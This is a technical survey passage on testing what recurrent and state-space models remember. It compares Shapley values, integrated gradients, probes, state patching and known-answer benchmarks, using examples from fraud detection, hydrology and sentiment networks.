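The fraud model converts categorical features into vectors, passes the events through a GRU layer and feeds the result to a feed-forward classifier. Suppose an analyst runs it on two sequences that differ only in event $k$, and writes $h'_t$ for the states of the second run. If the two states are equal at any step $m$ from $k$ onwards, they stay equal, because the same update then acts on the same inputs:

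$$h_m = h'_m \;\Rightarrow\; h_{m+1} = F(h_m, x_{m+1}) = F(h'_m, x_{m+1}) = h'_{m+1} \;\Rightarrow\; \dots \;\Rightarrow\; G(h_T) = G(h'_T).$$

Different outputs therefore require different states at every step from $k$ to $T$. An exact Shapley value is a weighted average of such output differences, so it can be nonzero only if the outputs differ for at least one coalition. If an event 20 steps back has a nonzero value, the state carried some trace of it for 20 steps in at least one altered sequence.

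The proof fails if the event has another route to the output:

- A bidirectional layer also reads the sequence backwards.
- Attention lets the model use an old position directly, as in hybrid models.
- Some models receive a window of the last few events at each step, so an event remains a direct input for several steps after it occurred. Mamba's short convolution has the same effect over a few tokens.
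- A later event may include a summary feature, such as "days since last password change". If the analyst recalculates that feature after replacing the password change, the effect travels through the later input. Conditional replacement can open the same route without the analyst noticing.

The proof also requires a score computed exactly by rerunning the model. A sampled score can differ from zero because of noise alone, and a relevance score depends partly on the rule used to divide credit.

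### A model that keeps only the latest event

Consider a model that stores the latest non-zero event and outputs it:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if } x_t \neq 0,\\ h_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A GRU can approximate this with an update gate that opens fully for any non-zero event. Let the inputs be 0.8 and then 1.0, with a background of zero. The output is 0 when background replaces both events, 0.8 with only the first event, 1.0 with only the second, and 1.0 with both. The Shapley values are

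$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8 - 0) + (1.0 - 1.0)\big] = 0.4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.0 - 0) + (1.0 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6.$$

The first event receives 40% of the credit for the output, even though the second event sets the final state to 1.0 whatever the first event was. The first event's score comes entirely from the coalition where background replaces the second event and the state stays at 0.8 to the end. The score shows that the model can carry the first event across a step, but in the real run the second event overwrote it.

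The effect grows with the length of the history. If 20 events all have the value 1.0, any one of them is enough to bring the output to 1, so each scores 0.05. The 19 older events together receive 95% of the output, and their equal scores make a model that retains only one event look as if it has perfect long memory.

Overwriting can even give the whole score to the event that was overwritten. With inputs of 1.0 and then 0.5, the output is 0.5, but the first event scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. Similarly, in Sequence B of the fraud study, an enrolment four steps back received most of the score and the current transaction almost none. These scores alone cannot rule out overwriting. Replacing only the enrolment and rerunning the model would show whether the prediction depended on it.

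Integrated gradients has the same weakness. Suppose the update gate opens gradually, so that $h_2 = (1 - x_2)\,x_1 + x_2 \cdot x_2$. At $x_2 = 1.0$ the gate is fully open and $h_2$ does not depend on $x_1$. But the path from the background passes through points where the gate is partly closed, so the method again gives 0.4 to the first event and 0.6 to the second.

A low score does not prove that the state lost the event. A state may store a password change perfectly in an entry that has no weight in the output, so the change scores zero in every coalition. In a simpler case, Bento and colleagues found two features that scored zero in every sequence they explained. Each feature had the same value throughout the data, so it always equalled its background value.

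### Containing, using and needing

To say that a hidden state carried an event can mean three different things, and each requires its own test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains information about the event | Decode the event from the state | Accuracy on new sequences is above that of the controls |
| The output uses that information | Change the part of the state that holds it | The output moves as it would for a different event |
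| The output needs events more than $k$ steps old | Restart the model with only the last $k$ events | The output changes |

The hidden state can contain an event that the output ignores. Even when the output does use stored information, it may not need it. Suppose the state records a customer's usual country, and the model lowers the fraud score for transfers to that country. Changing the stored country raises the score, so the output uses that information. But if an empty state happens to produce the same score as a matching country, the model would have made the same prediction without any history.

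### Decoding the event from the state

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that an analyst trains to predict some property of the event from the hidden state. For example, it might predict from $h_T$ whether a password change occurred 50 steps earlier. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out that probes reveal what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

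A probe can succeed even if the model has no memory of the event. Customers who change their password may log in from a new device for months afterwards, so the probe could infer the password change from yesterday's login. Randomising the event removes this problem. For each of several thousand histories, a program inserts either a password change or an ordinary login, with equal probability, 50 steps before the end. It leaves all later events unchanged, runs the model and saves $h_T$. The later events contain no information about which event was inserted, so if the probe's accuracy on new accounts is above 50%, the state must have carried that information.

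Two further controls help interpret the accuracy. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows how well it does by chance. Training it on the states of an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much information the recurrence retains without learning, since even random weights preserve some trace of recent inputs.

When a probe fails, the state may still contain the information in a form the probe cannot read. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested four ways of extracting representations from a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Features from the raw state collapsed completely when the input was not divided into patches, and the model's token outputs were severely anisotropic, meaning they pointed in similar directions and were hard to tell apart. The paper used RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, as a reference, and the problems appeared to be specific to this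 Mamba model. Comparing the states from two runs, one for each version of the event, requires no probe. If $h_T$ is identical in both runs, the state contains nothing that distinguishes the two versions.

### Why swapping the whole state repeats occlusion

Activation patching is a standard way to test whether a network uses an internal state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies a hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the original behaviour returns. In a transformer, information flows through many positions and layers in parallel, so patching a single position or layer helps to locate the information.

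In a purely recurrent model, patching the whole state adds nothing. Suppose an analyst replaces event $k$, saves the altered state $h'_m$ at some later step $m$, and inserts it into the real run. The next state is $F(h'_m, x_{m+1})$, which is exactly $h'_{m+1}$, and all later states match those of the altered run too. The output is therefore the one that the analyst already obtained by replacing the event. Every choice of $m$ gives this same result, so the experiment repeats occlusion at greater cost. (In an LSTM the whole state includes the cell state, and in a stacked model it includes the states of all layers.)

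The two runs contain more information than their outputs, however. The gap between their states,

$$D_m = \lVert h_m - h'_m \rVert,$$

shows how the trace of the event changes at each step. The table gives the gap after replacing the first event with zero in four small models. The halving model is the recurrence $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ from the section on computing Shapley values.

| Model | Inputs | Gap after each step | Change in output | Shapley value of first event |
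|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the latest non-zero event | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8, 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Outputs the current event, stores the first in an unread entry | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Halves its state at each step | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves its state, output capped at 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Occlusion gives zero for three of these models, but for different reasons. In the model that stores the latest event, the gap closes at step 2, so the state has lost the event by then. In the capped model and the model with the unread entry, the gap remains, but the output does not respond to it.

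In a long history, a sudden fall in the gap shows the step where the model lost the event. In Mamba, an analyst can then check the step size at that token. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) notes that a high step size nearly resets the state.

The size of the gap depends on the scale of the state, so it has to be measured relative to something. One option is to divide it by the typical distance between the states of two unrelated customers at the same step. A small gap can still matter if the output is sensitive to changes in that direction. For a linear readout $W$, the product $W(h_T - h'_T)$ gives the exact change in the output before any conversion to a probability.

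### Changing part of the state

Swapping only some entries of the state tests something that occlusion cannot, namely where the model keeps the information that it uses. Write $X'$ for the sequence with the event replaced and $f_{\text{swap}}$ for the output after the swap. The share of the event's effect that the swap reproduces is

$$R = \frac{f(X) - f_{\text{swap}}}{f(X) - f(X')}.$$

Suppose that replacing a password change lowers a fraud score from 0.80 to 0.12, and that swapping just one of 64 cells lowers it from 0.80 to 0.18. Then $R = 0.62/0.68 = 0.91$, so the swapped cell accounts for most of the effect. $R$ is negative if the swap moves the output in the opposite direction from replacing the event, and above 1 if it moves the output further in the same direction. If replacing the event doesn't change the output, the denominator is zero and there is no effect to locate.

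*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that, in patching, correlated variables may change together, the swap may create a state that the model never reaches by itself, and several mechanisms may have the same effect. It recommends control interventions on unrelated states. In the fraud example, the analyst could swap other cells of similar size and check that the score hardly changes.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, judges a swap by whether it produces the result that the donor state implies, not just a worse one. It also cautions that replacing a complete state can transfer several properties at once. For the fraud model, inserting a "no password change" value should bring the score close to 0.12, and the reverse swap should raise the score of an account without a password change. If both scores moved to 0.50 instead,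 that would suggest the swaps had damaged the computation.

Testing every subset of cells is impossible in a large state, but attribution can suggest which ones to test. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply integrated gradients to hidden units. A unit's contribution depends on both its activation and its effect on the output, so a highly active unit may contribute nothing or lower the output. In an image classifier, they removed the 2% of channels that contributed most to recognising black widow spiders. Accuracy fell greatly on that class but hardly changed on others. When they selected channels by activation instead, they had to remove more of them for a comparable effect.

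Melander and colleagues studied image classifiers and models of the retina, not recurrent sequence models. In a recurrent model, the analyst should calculate contributions at one chosen step. Adding them across steps would count the same information repeatedly, because the value at step 51 is computed from the value at step 50.

### Restarting the model from a recent event

To test whether a prediction needs distant events, the analyst can discard the state, run the model on only the last $k$ events, and compare the outputs:

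$$N(k) = f(x_1, \dots, x_T) - f(x_{T-k+1}, \dots, x_T).$$

If $N(20)$ is close to zero, the model could have produced nearly the same prediction from the last 20 events alone. Unlike occlusion, a restart can detect redundant events. In the earlier example of ten redundant events from one suspicious device, replacing them one at a time had no effect, but restarting the model after the last of them removes the full 0.80 they add to the fraud score. For a history of 139 events, testing every value of $k$ takes 9,730 state updates, far fewer than Shapley sampling needs.

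A restart cannot show which of the older events mattered. To isolate event $j$, the analyst can compare a run that starts at $j$ with one that starts at $j+1$. The difference is the event's effect when nothing precedes it, which may differ from its effect in the full history.

Starting from an empty state can also change the output by itself. The model may treat a customer with no history as a new customer, and new customers may have higher fraud scores. To reduce this effect, the analyst can run the model on the last $k$ events starting from the saved states of many other customers, then average the outputs. $N(k)$ then measures the effect specific to this customer's older history.

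TimeSHAP's pruning algorithm already runs a similar test, except that it replaces the older events with background events instead of starting the recent ones from an empty state. Subtracting the model's output in that run from the full prediction gives the joint effect of the older events. Bento and colleagues could therefore report, with no extra model runs, how much each alert depended on events more than five steps back. This would be better evidence about the need for memory than the tail of the Shapley profile.

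### River models with a snow cell

Hydrology is a good setting for comparing attribution with the contents of the hidden state, because winter snow may not reach the river until spring. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained two LSTMs, each with ten hidden units, to predict a river's daily flow from the previous 365 days of weather. One was for a basin where 56% of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and the other was for a basin without snow. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean flow, the models scored 0.76 and 0.72 respectively on test data.

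They applied integrated gradients to each prediction, added up the scores of the five weather variables for each day, and looked for the earliest day on which this sum changed noticeably. In the snowy basin, weather influenced the prediction for fewer than 10 to 20 days in summer. The span grew through the winter and reached 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, far enough back to include the start of the snow season. In the basin without snow, the span was 10 to 15 days in the dry season and had a median of about 120 days in the wet season.

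The seasonal pattern matches the physics, but the exact spans are less certain. Kratzert and colleagues chose the threshold for a noticeable change by hand, and summing scores across variables lets positive and negative values cancel. Their background of zeros represents average weather because they standardised the inputs. As in the overwriting example, attribution along a path from that background to the real weather can assign importance to days that the final state no longer reflects.

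Kratzert and colleagues also compared the cell states with snow and soil moisture simulated by an established hydrological model. Several cells had correlations above 0.5 with these quantities. They then applied integrated gradients to the final value of the cell that followed snow most closely. Precipitation raised the value and solar radiation lowered it, but only at temperatures around or below freezing. The cell began to fill in October 1999 as temperatures fell, and emptied when they rose.

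Attributing a cell's value is more informative about memory than attributing the output alone, because it connects past weather to something the model stores. The correlation between the cell and snow is weaker evidence, because snow follows the seasons and a cell that tracked only temperature could also correlate with it. A stricter test would compare deviations from the seasonal average to see whether the cell is higher in years with more snow. Kratzert and colleagues also could not explain why the cells correlated more strongly with groundwater storage in the basin where groundwater supplies less of the flow (44% against 66%), which conflicts with the physical interpretation.

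*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) found a similar correspondence in simulated data, where the true snowpack and soil water are known. An LSTM trained without either quantity still developed hidden features that correlated with both.

These comparisons support the claim that the state contains information about snow, but neither study changed the state to test whether the prediction depends on that information. A partial swap would be simple with ten units. An analyst could set the snow cell on 1 April to its value from a winter with little snow, leave the other cells and the later weather unchanged, and check whether the predicted spring flow falls.

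### Running totals in sentiment networks

A hidden state can preserve an event's effect without preserving the event itself. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, that classify reviews as positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). They searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero, and found that these lay close to a line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. Between words, the state stayed roughly where it was.

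Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes what remains of a word $k$ steps later:

$$\big(J^{\text{rec}}\big)^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, \ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x.$$

Here $J^{\text{rec}}$ and $J^{\text{inp}}$ are the Jacobians of the update with respect to the old state and the input. Each term of the sum is a mode, a pattern of activity that fades at its own rate. The vector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the word excites the mode, $r_a$ is the direction the mode moves the state, and $\lambda_a$ is the factor by which the mode shrinks at each step. The time constant $\tau_a = 1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$ is the number of words it takes the mode to shrink by a factor of $e$.

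Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an LSTM on Yelp reviews and found that its slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over an average review of 175 words, the slowest mode therefore keeps about 84% of its initial size and the next two about 17%. Most other modes fade much faster, but an early word can still influence the final state through these slow modes.

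However, the state mostly retains a running total of positive and negative words. In the simplest such model, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the inputs $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$ both give a final state of 3, but their Shapley values are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$ respectively. No probe could recover these scores from the final state, because it is the same for both inputs. The attribution is still correct, since removing an event changes the total by the event's value. It describes how the event contributed to the state, which may no longer contain the event's position or identity.

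A later study of the same kind of network, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used a toy task in which "extremely" affected only the next word and "not" affected the next four. A GRU trained on this task learned a similar line of fixed points, along with quickly fading modes that represented the modifiers. A "not" 100 words before the prediction could therefore receive a large Shapley value because it changed how the GRU counted the following words, even though the trace of "not" had long since disappeared. The gap between runs with and without "not" would remain because their running sentiment totals differ. A persistent gap shows that the event had a lasting effect, but not that the hidden state still identifies the event.

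The linear approximation is only roughly accurate over long distances. Its error was about 10% for a single step and accumulated over many steps, and a linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The estimate that 84% of a word's trace survives therefore needs to be confirmed by rerunning the full network.

### Many events in a small state

When the state must keep many events apart, the number of independent directions in it becomes important. Dobson and Ragni analyse this with a matrix of the final state's sensitivity to every input:

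$$J_T = \left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_1}\;\; \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_2}\;\; \cdots\;\; \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_T}\right].$$

The matrix has one row per entry of the state, so its rank (the number of independent directions) cannot exceed the size of the state. Because some directions may be negligibly weak, Dobson and Ragni also calculate the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure the strength of each direction and $\sigma_1$ is the largest.

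Suppose a sequence has 100 events, each with one feature and a sensitivity of size 1. If every event moves the state in the same direction, the stable rank is 1, and the state can hold only a combined total. If all 100 directions are at right angles, the stable rank is 100, and small changes to different events affect the state in different directions. A plot of gradient size against distance would be flat in both cases, so it cannot show whether the events can be distinguished from the state.

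Dobson and Ragni measured this in networks with 200 state entries over 100 steps. In a network with an orthogonal recurrent matrix, the sensitivities stayed well controlled in size, but the stable rank levelled off far below 200. Neither this network nor a plain one solved the adding problem, in which the model must add two marked numbers from a long list. The trained plain network was stable for about the last ten inputs, but its sensitivity rose sharply for older ones. A gradient profile would have made it look strongly dependent on distant inputs, although it had not learned the task.

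A low stable rank is a problem in tasks such as copying, where the model has to reproduce each event separately, but a sentiment classifier that needs only a total can work well with one direction. The measure describes small changes around one particular input, so it can miss an event that acts by opening a gate. Dobson and Ragni leave the effect of gating to future work, and their results do not show how LSTMs or GRUs compare.

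### Information that the output misreads

A study of intent detection illustrates the difference between a hidden state containing information and the network using it. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained recurrent networks to recognise what a user wants, such as a flight or a fare, from a short request. They tested whether the final states for each intent formed a separate cluster (separation) and whether the output weights for that intent pointed towards it (alignment). The table shows four of the 16 intents they examined in a GRU trained on airline queries. Separation and alignment each have a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of an intent that were correct with the share of that intent's true cases that the model found.

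| Intent | Test requests | Cluster separation | Output alignment | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Aircraft | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The GRU's hidden state separated requests for a flight number about as well as requests for a flight, but the model recognised only two of the eight flight-number requests. Its output weights did not match their cluster. An attribution method might therefore give the word "number" a low score for the correct intent, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the state had lost the word. Aircraft requests formed no clear cluster, but well-aligned output weights still identified most of them.

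The rarer intents have so few examples that one or two requests can change the figures considerably. Alignment also doesn't fully explain the model's choice, which depends on the length of the weight vectors and the scores of competing intents as well. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues computed no attribution scores and did not intervene on the state. A simple follow-up would be to retrain only the output weights while keeping the GRU fixed. If the network then recognised more flight-number requests, the state must already have contained the information. Because the requests are short, the study provides evidence about how a network reads its state, but not about how long the state retains information.

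### State interventions in Mamba

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on Mamba language models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) copied selected groups of internal activations from one input into another, and also set them to zero. It compared groups chosen by probes with groups found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features.

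| How the group was found | Causal effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The groups selected by probes had the weaker effects, which fits the distinction between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. No group was sufficient alone, and the paper concludes that several of them work together. A small change after swapping one group therefore does not show that the model does not use the information.

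*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used derivatives to identify the concepts present in the recurrent state and in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer at a single position. When models read a list of words, earlier words could still be recovered from the state as new ones arrived. The researchers then tried to steer the recent Mamba-3 model towards a chosen answer by changing its internal values. Changing only the state produced that answer in 16 of 90 trials, while changing both the state and the residual stream never did.

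The 16 successes are evidence that the state's contents can affect the output, since the researchers did not change the residual stream. But the success rate was low (18%), and the failure of the joint intervention has no obvious explanation. Two changes that are each plausible may together form a combination the model never encounters. To get evidence about a distant event, a researcher would have to change the state at the event's position and check whether the answer still changes hundreds of tokens later.

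## Checking methods on tasks and networks with known answers

A known-answer test applies an attribution method to a task or network whose relevant events the analyst already knows. It checks the method itself, whereas replacing an event and rerunning the model checks a single attribution score. Researchers have run known-answer tests on artificial tasks, on networks with hand-set weights and on sentences whose grammar determines the relevant word. Methods that did well on one test often failed another.

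### Adding and subtracting two hidden numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a sequence, or to subtract the second from the first. Each event has two entries. A relevant number appears in the upper entry with a zero below it, and all other numbers appear in the lower entry with a zero above:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

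The correct output for this sequence is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit on sequences of 4 to 10 events and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error on the test sequences was below 0.0001, so the networks had learned the tasks. A good method should give each of the two numbers a score close to its value (or minus its value, for the second number in subtraction) and give all other events a score of zero.

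The table shows the share of the total absolute score that each method gave to the two relevant events. If every event had the same score, the share would be about 15%. For the subtraction task, the last column shows the correlation between the second number and its score. This correlation should be −1.

| Method | Share, addition | Share, subtraction | Correlation, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
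| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 99.68% | 98.3% | −0.99 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% | −0.50 |
| Relevance propagation, half each | 54.09% | 42.3% | −0.29 |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% | −0.69 |
| Relevance propagation, absolute values | 18.01% | 15.1% | −0.23 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 18.14% | 15.0% | −0.08 |

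A network can add the upper entries regardless of their order. To subtract, it has to store whether the first number has already arrived, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make contextual decomposition inaccurate on this task.

They suggest that occlusion fails because every training input contained two relevant numbers, so the networks respond unpredictably when one is missing. This can't be the full explanation, because about three quarters of occlusion's total score went to irrelevant events, and occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place.

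The zeros that replace the event are a more likely cause. No training event had zeros in both entries. In the subtraction task, a zero in the lower entry always meant that a relevant number had arrived, so a network that learned this cue would treat an occluded event as a relevant number of size zero. It might then mistake 0.9 for the second number and subtract it. The same mistake wouldn't change the result in addition, where the order doesn't matter.

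Arras and colleagues did not test sampling methods such as SHAP, but Shapley values could run into a similar problem. Suppose a network treats a single relevant number as the first number and outputs it unchanged. For 0.9 and 0.6, the output is then 0 with neither number, 0.9 with the first alone, 0.6 with the second alone, and 0.3 with both. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[0.9 + (0.3 - 0.6)\big] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[0.6 + (0.3 - 0.9)\big] = 0.$$

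These scores are the exact Shapley values for this network, but the test would count them as wrong because the expected scores are 0.9 and −0.6. The expected scores describe what the network does when given two numbers, while a Shapley value also depends on what it does when given only one.

### Networks with hand-set weights

A trained network may solve a task perfectly but in an unexpected way. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, all of which solve their tasks perfectly.

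The simplest network checks whether a string has more a's than b's. The value of its single cell rises by a fixed amount for each a and falls by the same amount for each b. Two other networks check whether a string of the letters a to d contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily adjacent. One uses seven counters, four for the letters seen so far and three for the letters that complete a pair. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. This network's forget gate is always closed, so it replaces its state at every step. The fourth network keeps a stack of open brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

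Hao compared five methods on the two pair-finding networks. The test deletes the highest-scoring letter from a string, recomputes the scores, and repeats until no pair remains. The table gives the average percentage of letters deleted over 100 random strings, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
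| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counter network but did only slightly better than a random order on the automaton network, although the two networks give the same answer for every string.

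In the automaton network, saliency, gradient times input and relevance propagation gave a nonzero score only to the last letter of strings that contained a pair. Earlier letters can influence the new state only through the input gate. That gate is saturated, so it passes almost no gradient, and the all-to-signal rule that Hao used gives it no relevance. In the counter network, relevance propagation missed the first letter of each pair for a similar reason. An a doesn't change the counter for completed pairs, but it opens the gate that lets a later b change it. The moneybag in the coin game acted in the same way.

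Relevance propagation also had trouble with the network that counts a's and b's. If a string begins with equal numbers of each, the cell returns to almost zero, and the method often gave all of these letters a score of zero. This happened more often the more fully the gates opened, rising from 22% of the test strings with gates of 0.999 to 92% with gates of 0.99995. The cause seems to be the small constant that prevents division by zero in the propagation rule. When the cell's value is much smaller than this constant, the rule loses the relevance it should pass back to the letters. Two distant events that cancel each other could disappear from an explanation in the same way.

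By contrast, only relevance propagation gave reasonable results on the bracket task. It highlighted the matching bracket but also gave smaller scores to other open brackets. All three gradient-based methods gave scores of zero throughout because the network is heavily saturated.

Hao set most gates of the pair-finding networks to within about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of 0 or 1. Gates in a trained network are unlikely to saturate this much, so the tests may exaggerate how often gradient methods fail in practice.

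One result probably reflects a numerical error. Hao varied a factor $u$ that multiplies the letters as they enter the counter network. Integrated gradients gave visibly different scores for $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although the three networks were nearly identical. Because the letters enter only through this factor, the exact score of letter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^{u} \Phi_i(s)\,ds,$$

where $\Phi_i(s)$ is the slope of the output with respect to the letter after multiplication by the factor. This slope is almost zero beyond $s = 8$, so the exact scores are nearly the same for all three networks. The differences therefore most likely come from approximating the integral with too few points.

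### Two networks and the string aacb

Hao did not test Shapley values, but one can calculate them from the description of the networks. For example, the string aacb contains the pair ab. The output counts as 1 if the network answers yes and 0 otherwise, and zeros replace removed letters.

In the counter network, a zero input leaves the counters unchanged, so the answer is yes whenever the b and at least one a are present, with or without the c. The two a's and the b can come in six equally likely orders. The b completes a pair in the four orders where it does not come first. Each a completes a pair only in the one order where the b comes first and that a comes second.

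In the automaton network, a zero input resets the state to its starting value, so the answer is yes only if the second a, the c and the b are all present. A zero in any of these places either erases the a or removes the b. With a zero in the last place, the scores for yes and no are both zero, which counts as no here. Each of the three letters is equally likely to be the last one added, so each gets a third of the credit.

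| | a | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, counter network | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value, automaton network | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Occlusion, counter network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, automaton network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of Shapley values are exact. They differ because the networks give the same output for every string of letters but not for strings that contain zeros, which never occur in the task.

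The c in the automaton network gets a third of the credit only because a zero in its place would erase the state. Replacing it with any other letter would leave the answer at yes. Deleting letters instead of replacing them with zeros gives both networks the first set of scores, $(1/6, 1/6, 0, 2/3)$. A background of real letters also gives the two networks identical scores, although the values depend on the letters.

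The two networks also store different information. At the end of the string, the counter network holds the number of a's, while an automaton needs to store only that a pair has occurred. Two models can therefore agree on all real inputs but differ in what their hidden states store. An attribution method that only compares outputs on real inputs cannot detect this difference, and a method that uses unrealistic inputs may show it misleadingly, as with the c.

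### Sentences with a known subject

Grammar can provide known answers for real text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained recurrent networks to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is correct, the verb's subject should normally have the highest attribution score.

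They also built hybrid documents by joining ten sentences from different newsgroup posts. A classifier then assigned each hybrid to a topic, and a method was correct if its highest-scoring word came from a post on that topic. The table shows how often each method was correct. LIMSSE fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random extracts of one to six words.

| Method | Verb, GRU | Verb, LSTM | Topic, GRU | Topic, LSTM |
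|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| LIMSSE | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Word just before the verb | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

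LIMSSE was the best method for topics, but for verbs it did about as well as always choosing the word just before the verb. A six-word extract cannot show how a network links a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Testing LIMSSE only on topics would not reveal this weakness.

The scores for verbs also overstate how well the methods handle distance, because the subject stood directly before the verb in 66% of the sentences. Relevance propagation found the subject in 90% of sentences for the GRU, so it could have missed up to 29% of the subjects further away. Gradient times input on the LSTM could have missed up to 79% of them. An analyst studying distant events should report a method's accuracy separately for each distance.

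### Planted signals in time series

In their earlier experiments with a box of signal planted in random noise, Ismail and colleagues also tested an LSTM that passes the maximum of its hidden states over time to the classifier. This network correctly classified 99.9% of the sequences with an early box, but the similarity between saliency and box was 0.002. Its early states have a direct route to the output, so gradients that fade over many steps are unlikely to explain the low similarity. The similarity measure depends on the size of the gradients, so it may be partly responsible.

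*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended this design to 70 artificial datasets with 50 steps and 50 features. The datasets vary in the size, shape and position of the signal and in the kind of noise around it. The benchmark includes ten attribution methods, including a sampled version of Shapley values, and the reported results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%.

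Ismail and colleagues masked the highest-scoring cells and measured how far accuracy fell. They replaced each masked value with a new draw from the original noise distribution, so masking did not produce unrealistic inputs. For the LSTM, no method's accuracy curve clearly differed from that of a random ranking.

Across all architectures, the methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within them. When a step contained signal, they tended to give nearly all of its features high scores. This matters less to someone who only needs a score per event, but the LSTM results give little reason to trust even those scores. Sampling noise may have contributed to the poor result for Shapley values, since the benchmark scored 2,500 cells individually.

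Later tests with planted signals, described above, have had mixed results. TempShap did well, but its test used a short window with two strong signals, which is much easier than finding a single relevant event in a history of several hundred.

### What known answers cannot show

The designer of a task knows which inputs determine the label, but a trained network may use only some of them, or something else. Poerner and colleagues examined a sentence that begins "few if any events in history", in which "few" is as good a clue to a plural verb as the subject "events". A method that gives "few" the highest score may be describing the network correctly, even though this counts as an error on the test.

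The box datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. In the versions with a large box, at least 875 of the 2,500 cells contain signal. With Gaussian noise, each of these cells has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A network that averages $k$ of them classifies a sequence correctly with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Three cells give 95.8% accuracy, and nine give 99.9%. A network could therefore meet the accuracy requirement while ignoring more than 99% of the box, and a correct explanation of that network would leave most of the box blank.

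Redundancy doesn't explain the LSTM result, however. If the network used only a few cells, a good method would have found them, and accuracy would have fallen quickly once they were removed. If it used the whole box, a good method's ranking would have removed the box much sooner than a random ranking.

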